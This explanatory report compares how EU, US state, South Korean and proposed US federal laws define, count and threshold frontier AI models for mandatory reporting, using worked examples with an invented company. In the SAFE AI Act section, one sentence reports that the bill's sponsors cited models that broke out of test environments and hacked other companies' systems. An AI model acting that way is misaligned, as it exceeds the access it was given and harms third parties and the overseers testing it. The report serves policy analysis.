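# Defining and counting frontier AI models for mandatory government reporting

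## Why governments want a count, and which laws require reports

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model among the most advanced of its time. Since 2023 the European Union, South Korea and several American states have passed laws requiring developers of such models to report to a public authority or publish reports. Depending on the law, developers must announce that a model exists, explain how they test for dangerous abilities, or notify officials within days of a serious incident. The laws define the models they cover in different ways, and the methods for deciding when two models count as one also differ.

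An agency that receives such reports has to know how many models it oversees, which company is responsible for each, and whether any are missing. Missing models are hard to detect because the filings cover only the companies that filed. To find gaps, officials need an independent estimate of how many filings there should be, so the rule must be clear enough that a well-informed outsider could apply it and arrive at the same number.

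The count also affects government staffing and company penalties. If government evaluators must test every model before a company uses it, the number of models determines their workload. If a penalty runs per violation per day, a company that has failed to report four models may owe four times as much as a company that has failed to report one, so it has a reason to argue that the four are versions of a single model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with rules abroad by the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that governments still disagree on key definitions and questions of scope, and that such details look small but have often blocked new laws.

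### What there is to count

Most of these laws start from the idea of a foundation model. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a typical definition, under which a foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output, and adapts to many distinct tasks. A model that can draft a contract, write code and explain an X-ray report meets this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not.

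A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input becomes an output. The weights start out more or less random. In the first large training run, which can take weeks or months, the developer's computers work through an enormous body of text and other data, predicting each next fragment and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The developer then post-trains it by training it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever scored well (reinforcement learning). Post-training changes the weights, so it produces a new list of numbers. A developer can post-train the result of one large run in several different ways, producing several lists from the same original.

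A model's weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further, and some developers publish their weights so that others can do this (open weights). Other developers keep the file on their own machines and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers without giving the customer the weights.

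The size of a model's training is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into making it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The laws set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A leading data-centre chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 25,000 chips running at full speed would need 46 days. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, whereas FLOP per second is a speed, and some rules use both.

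### Three choices in every reporting law

Anyone drafting a reporting law has to choose a population, a reporting unit and a starting moment. The population is the set of models or companies the law covers, such as every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reporting unit is what counts as one item, which could be a set of weights, a version, a product or a developer. The starting moment is the event that triggers the duty to report, such as the beginning of training or the first sale.

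The choices are easy to confuse, and an invented case helps distinguish them. A company begins a training run in March, and the run passes 10^26 FLOP in May. The company post-trains the resulting model into a chat assistant and a coding model, and starts selling both in July. It keeps the original model for its own researchers. A second company sells the chat assistant under a different name.

The number of frontier models in this example depends on what is counted. In August there is one developer, one training run, three sets of weights, and two products on the market, or three if the reseller's version counts separately. The number also depends on when a law takes effect in a model's development. In April, a regulator whose law applies from the start of training already has a model to oversee, while a regulator whose law applies at release has none until July. Each of these counts is correct,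 but they can't be compared without knowing what was counted and at what stage.

### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

The first American attempt at mandatory reporting was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. The requirement took effect unusually early in a model's development, applying even to companies that had only shown an intent to develop such a model.

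In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make reporting under the order routine. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or that they planned to start within six months, and then answer a list of follow-up questions. The same duty would have applied to companies that owned a computing cluster with a theoretical peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

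For an agency worried about missing models, this design was better than most that came later. Companies would have reported their plans, so the department would have heard of a model before it existed. A company that had reported once would have had to confirm in later quarters that it had nothing new, so the department could have noticed a missing report. The cluster test would have identified firms able to train a frontier model, even if they did not admit to training one. The rule could still have missed a newcomer that rented its computing power and never filed. The design was never tested, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final.

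Federal policy has since moved partway back. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The scheme is voluntary, so it cannot supply a count, because a developer that stays out looks the same as one with nothing to declare.

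### The laws and bills in December 2026

The table gives the status of each measure. The compute figures are totals over a model's training, and the laws differ on how much later training counts toward the total.

| Law or bill | Status | Models covered | Who files | What, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies developing such a model or intending to | Training activities, security of weights, safety test results; on a continuing basis |
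| Commerce Department rule (2024 proposal) | Never final | Above 10^26 FLOP; also large computing clusters | US companies and individuals | Notice each quarter, looking six months ahead; then answers to questions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In application since August 2025 | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the European Commission can also designate models | The model's provider | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it |
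| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers; large ones owe more | Public report at deployment; serious incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open | Above 10^26 FLOP | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Registration; published safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours |
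| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Frontier models, under a statute close to California's | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports; yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP, by decree, plus further conditions | AI businesses | Results of risk assessment and mitigation, to the science ministry |
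| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Bill; revised late 2026 | July text: above 10^26 FLOP | July text: frontier developers; large ones owe more | July text: registration, public report at deployment, incident reports |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Bill, introduced 3 December 2026 | Advanced AI models | Developers seeking release | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Frontier models | Frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports; government tests before internal or external deployment |

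The European rule comes closest to a census of models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, each notice covers a particular model, and the Commission must publish a list of models in the Act's top category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). The two-week notification period can start before training ends, because a provider often knows from its plans that a run will cross 10^25. In the invented case above, the Commission might hear of the model in March or April.

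American state laws focus more on companies than on individual models. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted statutes built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies as their common core. In California, a developer publishes a report on its own website when it deploys a new frontier model, so the state has to assemble its own list of models from what companies have posted. New York is adding a register of developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes registration as already open ahead of the law's start in January, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

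Later drafters have borrowed from California's law, SB 53, and New York's March 2026 amendments brought the text of the RAISE Act closer to it. How California applies SB 53 therefore matters well outside the state, as Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year.

### The federal proposals

No federal bill on frontier AI has become law. The current legislative effort began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the draft's frontier-model provisions as the most important to many developers. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*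 (2026).

The July text shows all three choices in one document. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. But the government would register companies, not models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large frontier developers (those above a spending and revenue threshold) would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would keep a public registry. Individual models would appear only in the transparency reports that every frontier developer would have to publish.

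A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, but its transparency report is not due until it deploys one, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count as deployment. A company can therefore be a frontier developer for months without having deployed a model.

The bill uses "substantial modification" in two different senses. A developer must file a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, and the U.S. House of Representatives text defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include adding a feature and releasing the weights, so a developer could owe a new report without changing any weights. The definition of a frontier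 model uses the same phrase for a kind of further training, listed with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whose compute counts toward the total. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write criteria for what qualifies.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, so the July figures are best treated as its initial proposal. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the revised bill with two new rival bills in early December and judged it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. It would leave the checking to independent verification organisations.

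The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The definition of the reporting unit matters more under licensing than under any other design here, because somebody must decide whether a model's approval also covers later updates.

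The SAFE AI Act would start government involvement earlier. Evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. The bill's sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released the draft text on 2 December, as Targeted News Service also reported. Jacobs's office had published an outline two weeks before in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and justified it by citing models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A law that applied only after release would not cover a model that did this during testing. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

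The July FRONTIER text would have barred states from imposing new obligations of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its stated targets were the laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. If one of them passes, a developer could have to report on the same model to the federal government and all three states, which could reconcile their figures only if they agreed on what counts as the same model.

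## What counts as one model, and when the developer is counted instead

A reporting law could count sets of weights, dated versions, model families, named products or developers. These are easy to confuse, partly because people call nearly all of them "models".

The narrowest way to define a model is as a single set of weights. Two sets are the same if every number in them matches, so an engineer with both files can settle a dispute in minutes. This definition is much too narrow for a regulator, because a developer that sells one model may hold hundreds of files, and no agency would want a report on each. Developers save copies throughout training (checkpoints) because runs often fail and have to restart from an earlier point. Compressing a model to run on cheaper chips also produces a new file.

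A dated version is a copy of a model that the developer has frozen and labelled so that customers know which behaviour they are paying for. In 2024 OpenAI offered versions of GPT-4o dated May, August and November, all under the same name. Outsiders can count dated versions from a company's documentation for programmers, but they see only the versions the company chose to label.

A model family is a group of models that a developer releases under a shared generation name, usually in several sizes. Anthropic's Claude 3 family, for example, consisted of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Models in a family can differ greatly in ability and cost, so a count of families mostly reflects how companies name their models.

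A named product is what a customer signs up for. ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-4o was a model that ran inside it. Besides a model's weights, a product can include standing instructions, safety filters and web search tools, and a company can quickly rename or split it.

The developer is the company or other body that trains the models. Governments are used to this unit, since they already register companies for tax and many other purposes.

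One underlying model can be released as several products. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. It isn't obvious whether a safety agency should count models or products, because the abilities come from the weights, but the danger also depends on who has access and which safeguards apply. A sensible register would probably list one model with two access arrangements.

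A single product name can also cover several sets of weights. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software called a router sent each ChatGPT question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. Developers now also build systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work on parts of a task in parallel, which is a harder version of the same problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should not assume such a system is less dangerous than one full-size model just because each small model took less compute to train.

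### An invented company with five models

The company in this example makes four models, and an outside firm makes a fifth from one of them.

| Model | How it came about | Training compute (FLOP) | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The company pre-trains it from scratch | 9 × 10^25 | Nobody outside the company; not sold |
| Main | The company post-trains Base | 2 × 10^25 more, so 1.1 × 10^26 in all | Customers, under two product names |
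| Small | The company distils it from Main, training it on Main's outputs | 5 × 10^24 | Anyone, because the company publishes the weights |
| Internal | The company trains it from scratch in a separate run | 5 × 10^26 | Staff only |
| Tuned | An outside firm fine-tunes Small | 1 × 10^24 more | The outside firm's customers |

Excluding checkpoints, an engineer would count five sets of weights, while a shopper would see four products: Main under its two names, Small, and Tuned. The shopper would not see Internal, which took more than four times as much compute as all the others combined.

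### The European rule: one large training run, one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the most definite rule on when two models count as one. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. Anything the provider then makes from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. The Commission takes this approach because providers work through repeated and interlinked steps, such as distillation, compression and merging of weights, which make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

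The AI Act itself left room for a narrower reading. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, mentions models "modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission applies this only to changes made by other firms, which it assesses under a separate test. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes later development by the original provider as "never a new model". The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

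Under the rule, the five sets of weights in the invented company example count as three models. Base, Main and Small are one model because the company made all three from a single large run. Internal is the second because it came from a separate run. Tuned is the third because an outside firm made it, and the rule merges only changes that the provider makes or commissions.

The three models would not lead to three notices, though. If the company sells in the EU, it must notify the Commission of the model that includes Base, Main and Small, which is far above 10^25 FLOP. Whether it must also report Internal depends on how its staff use it. The Commission treats a model that nobody outside the company can use as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. The firm behind Tuned would have no obligations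 as a provider, because it used a fifth as much compute as went into Small and the Commission's rough threshold for outside firms is a third. An official list might therefore have one or two entries for this company, depending on whether Internal counts.

The rule has administrative advantages. A provider can't raise or lower its count by renaming models, and officials don't have to judge whether each update is big enough to matter. Updates still get scrutiny, because the provider has to keep its documentation current and assess systemic risks continuously for as long as the model is in use.

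The drawback is that one entry can cover very different products, such as Small, a file that anyone can download and alter, and Main, a service that the company can switch off. The count can also stay the same after a large gain in ability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and OpenAI achieved this through heavy use of reinforcement learning in post-training. A provider that makes a similar gain by post-training a model from an old training run is still counted as having one model in Europe.

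The rule is also unclear about how to treat a merger of weights from two separate large runs. The Commission mentions merging as one reason for reading "model" broadly, but a model with two starting points doesn't fit a lifecycle that begins with one. It may also get harder to decide which run was "foundational" as post-training grows. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from around 1 percent when compute thresholds first appeared, and many observers expected the share to rise.

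### American texts: a new report after a "substantial modification"

American legislators ask whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, but they have not written a rule for when two models are the same. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified", but it requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the March 2026 rewrite of the RAISE Act, copies both the phrase and this arrangement.

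Each large developer writes its own test for whether a change to a model is substantial. The arguments for this are that developers know their models better than legislators do, the test is public, and New York can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, up to $3 million for each repeat violation. But using different tests makes the reports useless for counting models. If one company treats every retraining as substantial and another treats almost none as substantial, the first may publish ten reports in a year and the second two, even if their models changed by the same amount. A company may also put the required information inside a longer document such as a system card (the report on tests and risks that often accompanies a release), so the number of documents may not match the number of models. Smaller frontier developers, who don't have to publish a framework,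 needn't state a test at all.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act does define the term by changes in deployment, so the invented company would owe a new report if it published Main's weights next year. Offering Main under a second name with weaker safeguards could also count, if the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Suppose instead that the company post-trains Main again, so that it becomes much better at finding software flaws, and replaces the old weights with the new ones under the same names. That might not count as a change in how the company deploys the model. It might count as a "new" model, but the July text leaves that word undefined, and the criteria it asks the Under Secretary to write cover only modifications. In Europe the company would update its documentation and risk assessment without filing a new notice, and in California the answer would depend on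 what the company had written in its own framework. A safety agency would want to hear about this kind of update, but none of these texts clearly requires a separate report on it.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should stop trying to draw these lines and instead regulate large AI companies as such, with duties that cover everything a company does with its models. Their argument is partly about the weaknesses of compute thresholds and partly about the model as a unit of regulation.

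A reporting rule has to define what counts as a new model. Developers make models by fine-tuning existing ones, combining them and adding software around them. A strict definition would require a disclosure for every small change to the weights or the customer interface, while a loose one may miss the changes that matter, since nobody is sure which technical features create the risk.

They also point to dangers that no list of models would capture. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from theft by a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example when a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons is combined with a weaker model that has some of that knowledge.

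Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on a comparison between drugs and banks. American regulators approve individual drugs, which works because what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug doesn't usually make it riskier. A financial product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's procedures fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan see AI as closer to banking because a company keeps running and changing its models after release, and a fault in its procedures can spread to every model it makes. That seems right for models sold through an API. The comparison is weaker for a model like Small, since the company can't change or recall a file once other people have copied it.

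Under their scheme, a covered company would regularly report to the government or the public whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whatever the company called the result. Some laws would need documents for individual models, such as a description of how each is supposed to behave. For these, the company could decide what counted as one model, as long as every public model had an up-to-date document. They write that "nothing of legal significance" would then depend on where one model ends and another begins.

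The scheme is a good way to decide who should file and when, but it only partly settles what to count. Identifying a "substantial capability gain" takes much the same judgment as deciding whether a model is "substantially modified", as Ball and Ramakrishnan more or less accept when they say that the problems of detecting and measuring new abilities would remain. An agency whose own staff must test each model still needs to know how many there are, and if companies draw their own boundaries, the totals won't be comparable. The scheme does remove the advantage of calling something an update, because an update that brings a large gain triggers the same disclosure as a new model.

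The regular reports would also help an agency notice a missing filing, since a company with nothing new would have to say so. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* takes the opposite view of a similar duty in SB 53, the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, and raises the concern that filings with nothing new will bury the useful ones. That is a fair concern about reading time, but an empty filing still helps an agency check that its list is complete.

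New York's register is already organised by company. The disclosure statement must give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the statute doesn't require the developer to list its models. A proposal on Lawfare would likewise make all frontier developers members of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind its members.

### Where the laws set the size tiers

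A law that covers companies needs a test of size, and legislators have used revenue, spending or both.

| Law or proposal | Size test | Period | Also needs a model above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, "large frontier developer" | Over $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Previous calendar year | Yes |
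| FRONTIER Act, July text, "large" | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months, checked monthly | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, "very large" | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months, checked monthly | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | At least $100 million in spending, with $5 million on a single model | Past year | No |
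| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample wording | Over $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI | Previous calendar year, or planned for the current one | No |

The FRONTIER Act's lower tier is less demanding than it looks. Its $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of the Ball and Ramakrishnan figure, and its $50 million in revenue averages about $17 million a year. The upper tier exists because the July text would require very large developers to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety work, with a report at least every six months.

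New York has used both kinds of test. Its original law covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March amendments replaced this with California's revenue figure, which narrowed the group of companies subject to the additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

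Revenue is easier to check than spending on AI. Listed companies publish their revenue, and California's version uses the previous calendar year, so a company knows each January whether it meets the threshold. Spending on AI is closer to what legislators care about, but companies don't report it in a standard form. The July text has its own definition, which covers development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. An outsider could not calculate that figure from published accounts.

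By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must favour simple tests that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. The department cannot change the definitions itself. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Under Secretary could raise the dollar amounts directly but not lower them.

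### Objections to counting by company

A company could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its research spending across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of this tactic in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that it would be especially obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The laws address it by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. California's definition of an affiliate covers control "directly or indirectly". The July text of the FRONTIER Act refers only to control through an intermediary, so on a literal reading a subsidiary that the parent owns directly would not be an affiliate. This looks like a drafting error, but lawyers could exploit it.

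Size tests are slow to cover new entrants because they rely on past figures. A company whose annual revenue passes $500 million in February 2027 does not become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan include planned spending in their sample wording to deal with this, and the FRONTIER Act's monthly check would shorten the delay. California also counts anyone who starts training a model meant to pass 10^26 FLOP as a frontier developer from that moment, whatever their revenue. They must report serious incidents and publish a basic report at release.

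The more serious gap concerns capable companies with little revenue. A laboratory with rich investors can spend billions on training before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act's July text counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory with no sales would never qualify, however much it spent. If it also released nothing, it would have to report serious incidents but would not have to register or produce a transparency report. A test based on spending alone, like the Michigan bill's, would cover it.

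Size tests miss small teams that build dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating the largest firms would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. They write that strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislators knowingly left the same gap, noting in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

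The opposite complaint is that a revenue test can cover companies whose models aren't dangerous. A bank or retailer with billions in revenue might train a large customer service model that is worse than what anyone can download for free. If the model had passed 10^26 FLOP, California would require the company to have the same safety framework as a leading AI laboratory. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls such over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A test based on AI spending would exempt the company unless it spent as much on AI as a leading laboratory, which is a good reason to prefer spending to revenue.

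The laws in force also limit the damage by requiring at least one model above the compute threshold before a company's size matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step that still has some of the faults of a compute test. But the hybrid makes most arguments about what counts as one model irrelevant to coverage. The invented company is a frontier developer in California whether Main and Small are one model or two, and whether Main has two names or ten, because a single model above 10^26 FLOP is enough. A company that wants to stay outside the law has to dispute the compute figure instead.

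## Training compute as the dividing line

A company's compute figure is always an estimate, so the company has some room to dispute it. The company can estimate the figure from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips it used and how long they ran.

### Two ways to calculate the figure

Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

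Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the training compute for Base, the invented company's unreleased starting model.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts" that use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters belong in the formula. If Base used a tenth of its trillion parameters for each token, its figure would fall to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B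 with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one.

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually 20 to 60 percent for large language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 35 percent utilisation and passes 10^26 FLOP after about 33 days. It would take 19 days at 60 percent utilisation and 58 days at 20 percent.

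The methods usually agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues report that the results differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both. The researchers propose requiring companies to report both figures and use the geometric mean. The European Commission lets a provider choose its method, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and the provider documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. The average gap between the methods is also wider than this margin, so a provider near the threshold has a reason to choose whichever gives the lower estimate.

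### What counts towards the total

The EU AI Act counts compute used in activities meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment. The Commission says providers should generally count all compute that contributed to those abilities, with a list of exceptions that may change. California's SB 53 counts compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but gives no further detail. Erben and colleagues propose counting compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material so specific to the model's current state that it would be of little use for training another model.

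The table compares the three approaches. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. A teacher is a model whose outputs are used to train another model, and a reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first large training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
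| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if other models could learn from the data | Unspecified |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unspecified |
| Training models that the developer then merges | Counts | Counts, with any shared training counted once | Unspecified |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unspecified |
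| Training a teacher or reward model | Doesn't count | Usually doesn't count | Unspecified |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unspecified |
| Answering users after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unspecified |

The rule on synthetic data can decide whether a model is covered. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. Generating one token with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. If the invented company had generated six trillion private tokens for Base with such a model, it would have used another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, taking Base from 9 × 10^25 to just over 10^26. The Commission would count that compute, but California's statute doesn't make clear whether to include it.

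Combining models causes even bigger differences in the compute count. Suppose a company builds a mixture of experts from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The total appears to be 10^26 under the Commission's wording. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that a company could use this rule to hide compute.

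The legal figure leaves out experiments, so it is much smaller than a company's total compute use. According to *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving customers. Excluding experiments is reasonable if the aim is to compare models, since researchers can apply what they learn from experiments to every later model. But a company that uses a lot of compute to find an efficient training recipe can then report a low figure for a very strong model.

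A 10^26 threshold that includes the developer's own post-training covers two of the invented company's models. Internal, at 5 × 10^26, is far above the threshold. Main, at 1.1 × 10^26, is only 10 percent above it and would fall below it if post-training didn't count. Base is 10 percent below the threshold, and Small and Tuned are far below it. With a 30 percent margin of error, Main's true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. California's statute sets no margin, so the company and the state could honestly disagree about whether Main is a frontier model. The company itself is covered either way because Internal is so far above the threshold.

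### What an outsider can work out

Outsiders can rarely use the formula based on parameters and tokens, because developers treat both numbers as trade secrets. Information about chips is easier to find. Companies often announce their big clusters, and Meta has reported that it used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B.

Suppose a journalist learns that a company ran 100,000 chips on one model for 60 days. At 20 to 60 percent utilisation, the total is between 1.0 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so the model has almost certainly passed the American threshold. If the run lasted 30 days, the range is 5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, and the journalist can't tell whether the model passed. Outside estimates can distinguish a 10^25 model from a 10^26 one, but they aren't precise enough for a case like Main.

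Regulators could get better data from cloud companies, whose billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This gives an upper limit on the size of a run. But Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can split its training between providers, that some developers own their data centres, and that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. Comparing a company's two estimates would expose mistakes but wouldn't reliably catch a company that falsified both.

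Another suggestion is to check reported compute against test scores and question companies whose models perform unusually well for the compute they report. But an honest company with a more efficient training method would look the same as one that underreported its compute.

### The argument for a compute threshold

The argument has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
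2. More capable models pose greater risks.
3. A developer knows a model's compute before releasing it, and can estimate it before training.
4. Other people can check the figure.

Heim and Koessler (2024), both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The later European study has the same main title.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured in training. As developers put more compute into the first large run, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls in a predictable way, and models with lower loss tend to do better on useful tasks. Scaling laws predict average performance across many tests better than performance on any one task, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. That is a weakness for safety agencies, which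 tend to worry about particular abilities such as finding software flaws.

The link between capability and risk is weaker. Heim and Koessler accept that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, how well society can defend itself, and whether a given ability helps attackers more than defenders. Better models can be safer in some ways, because they make fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. Nobody had the data in 2024 to say which effect was stronger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions based on such proxies tend to drift from their original purpose.

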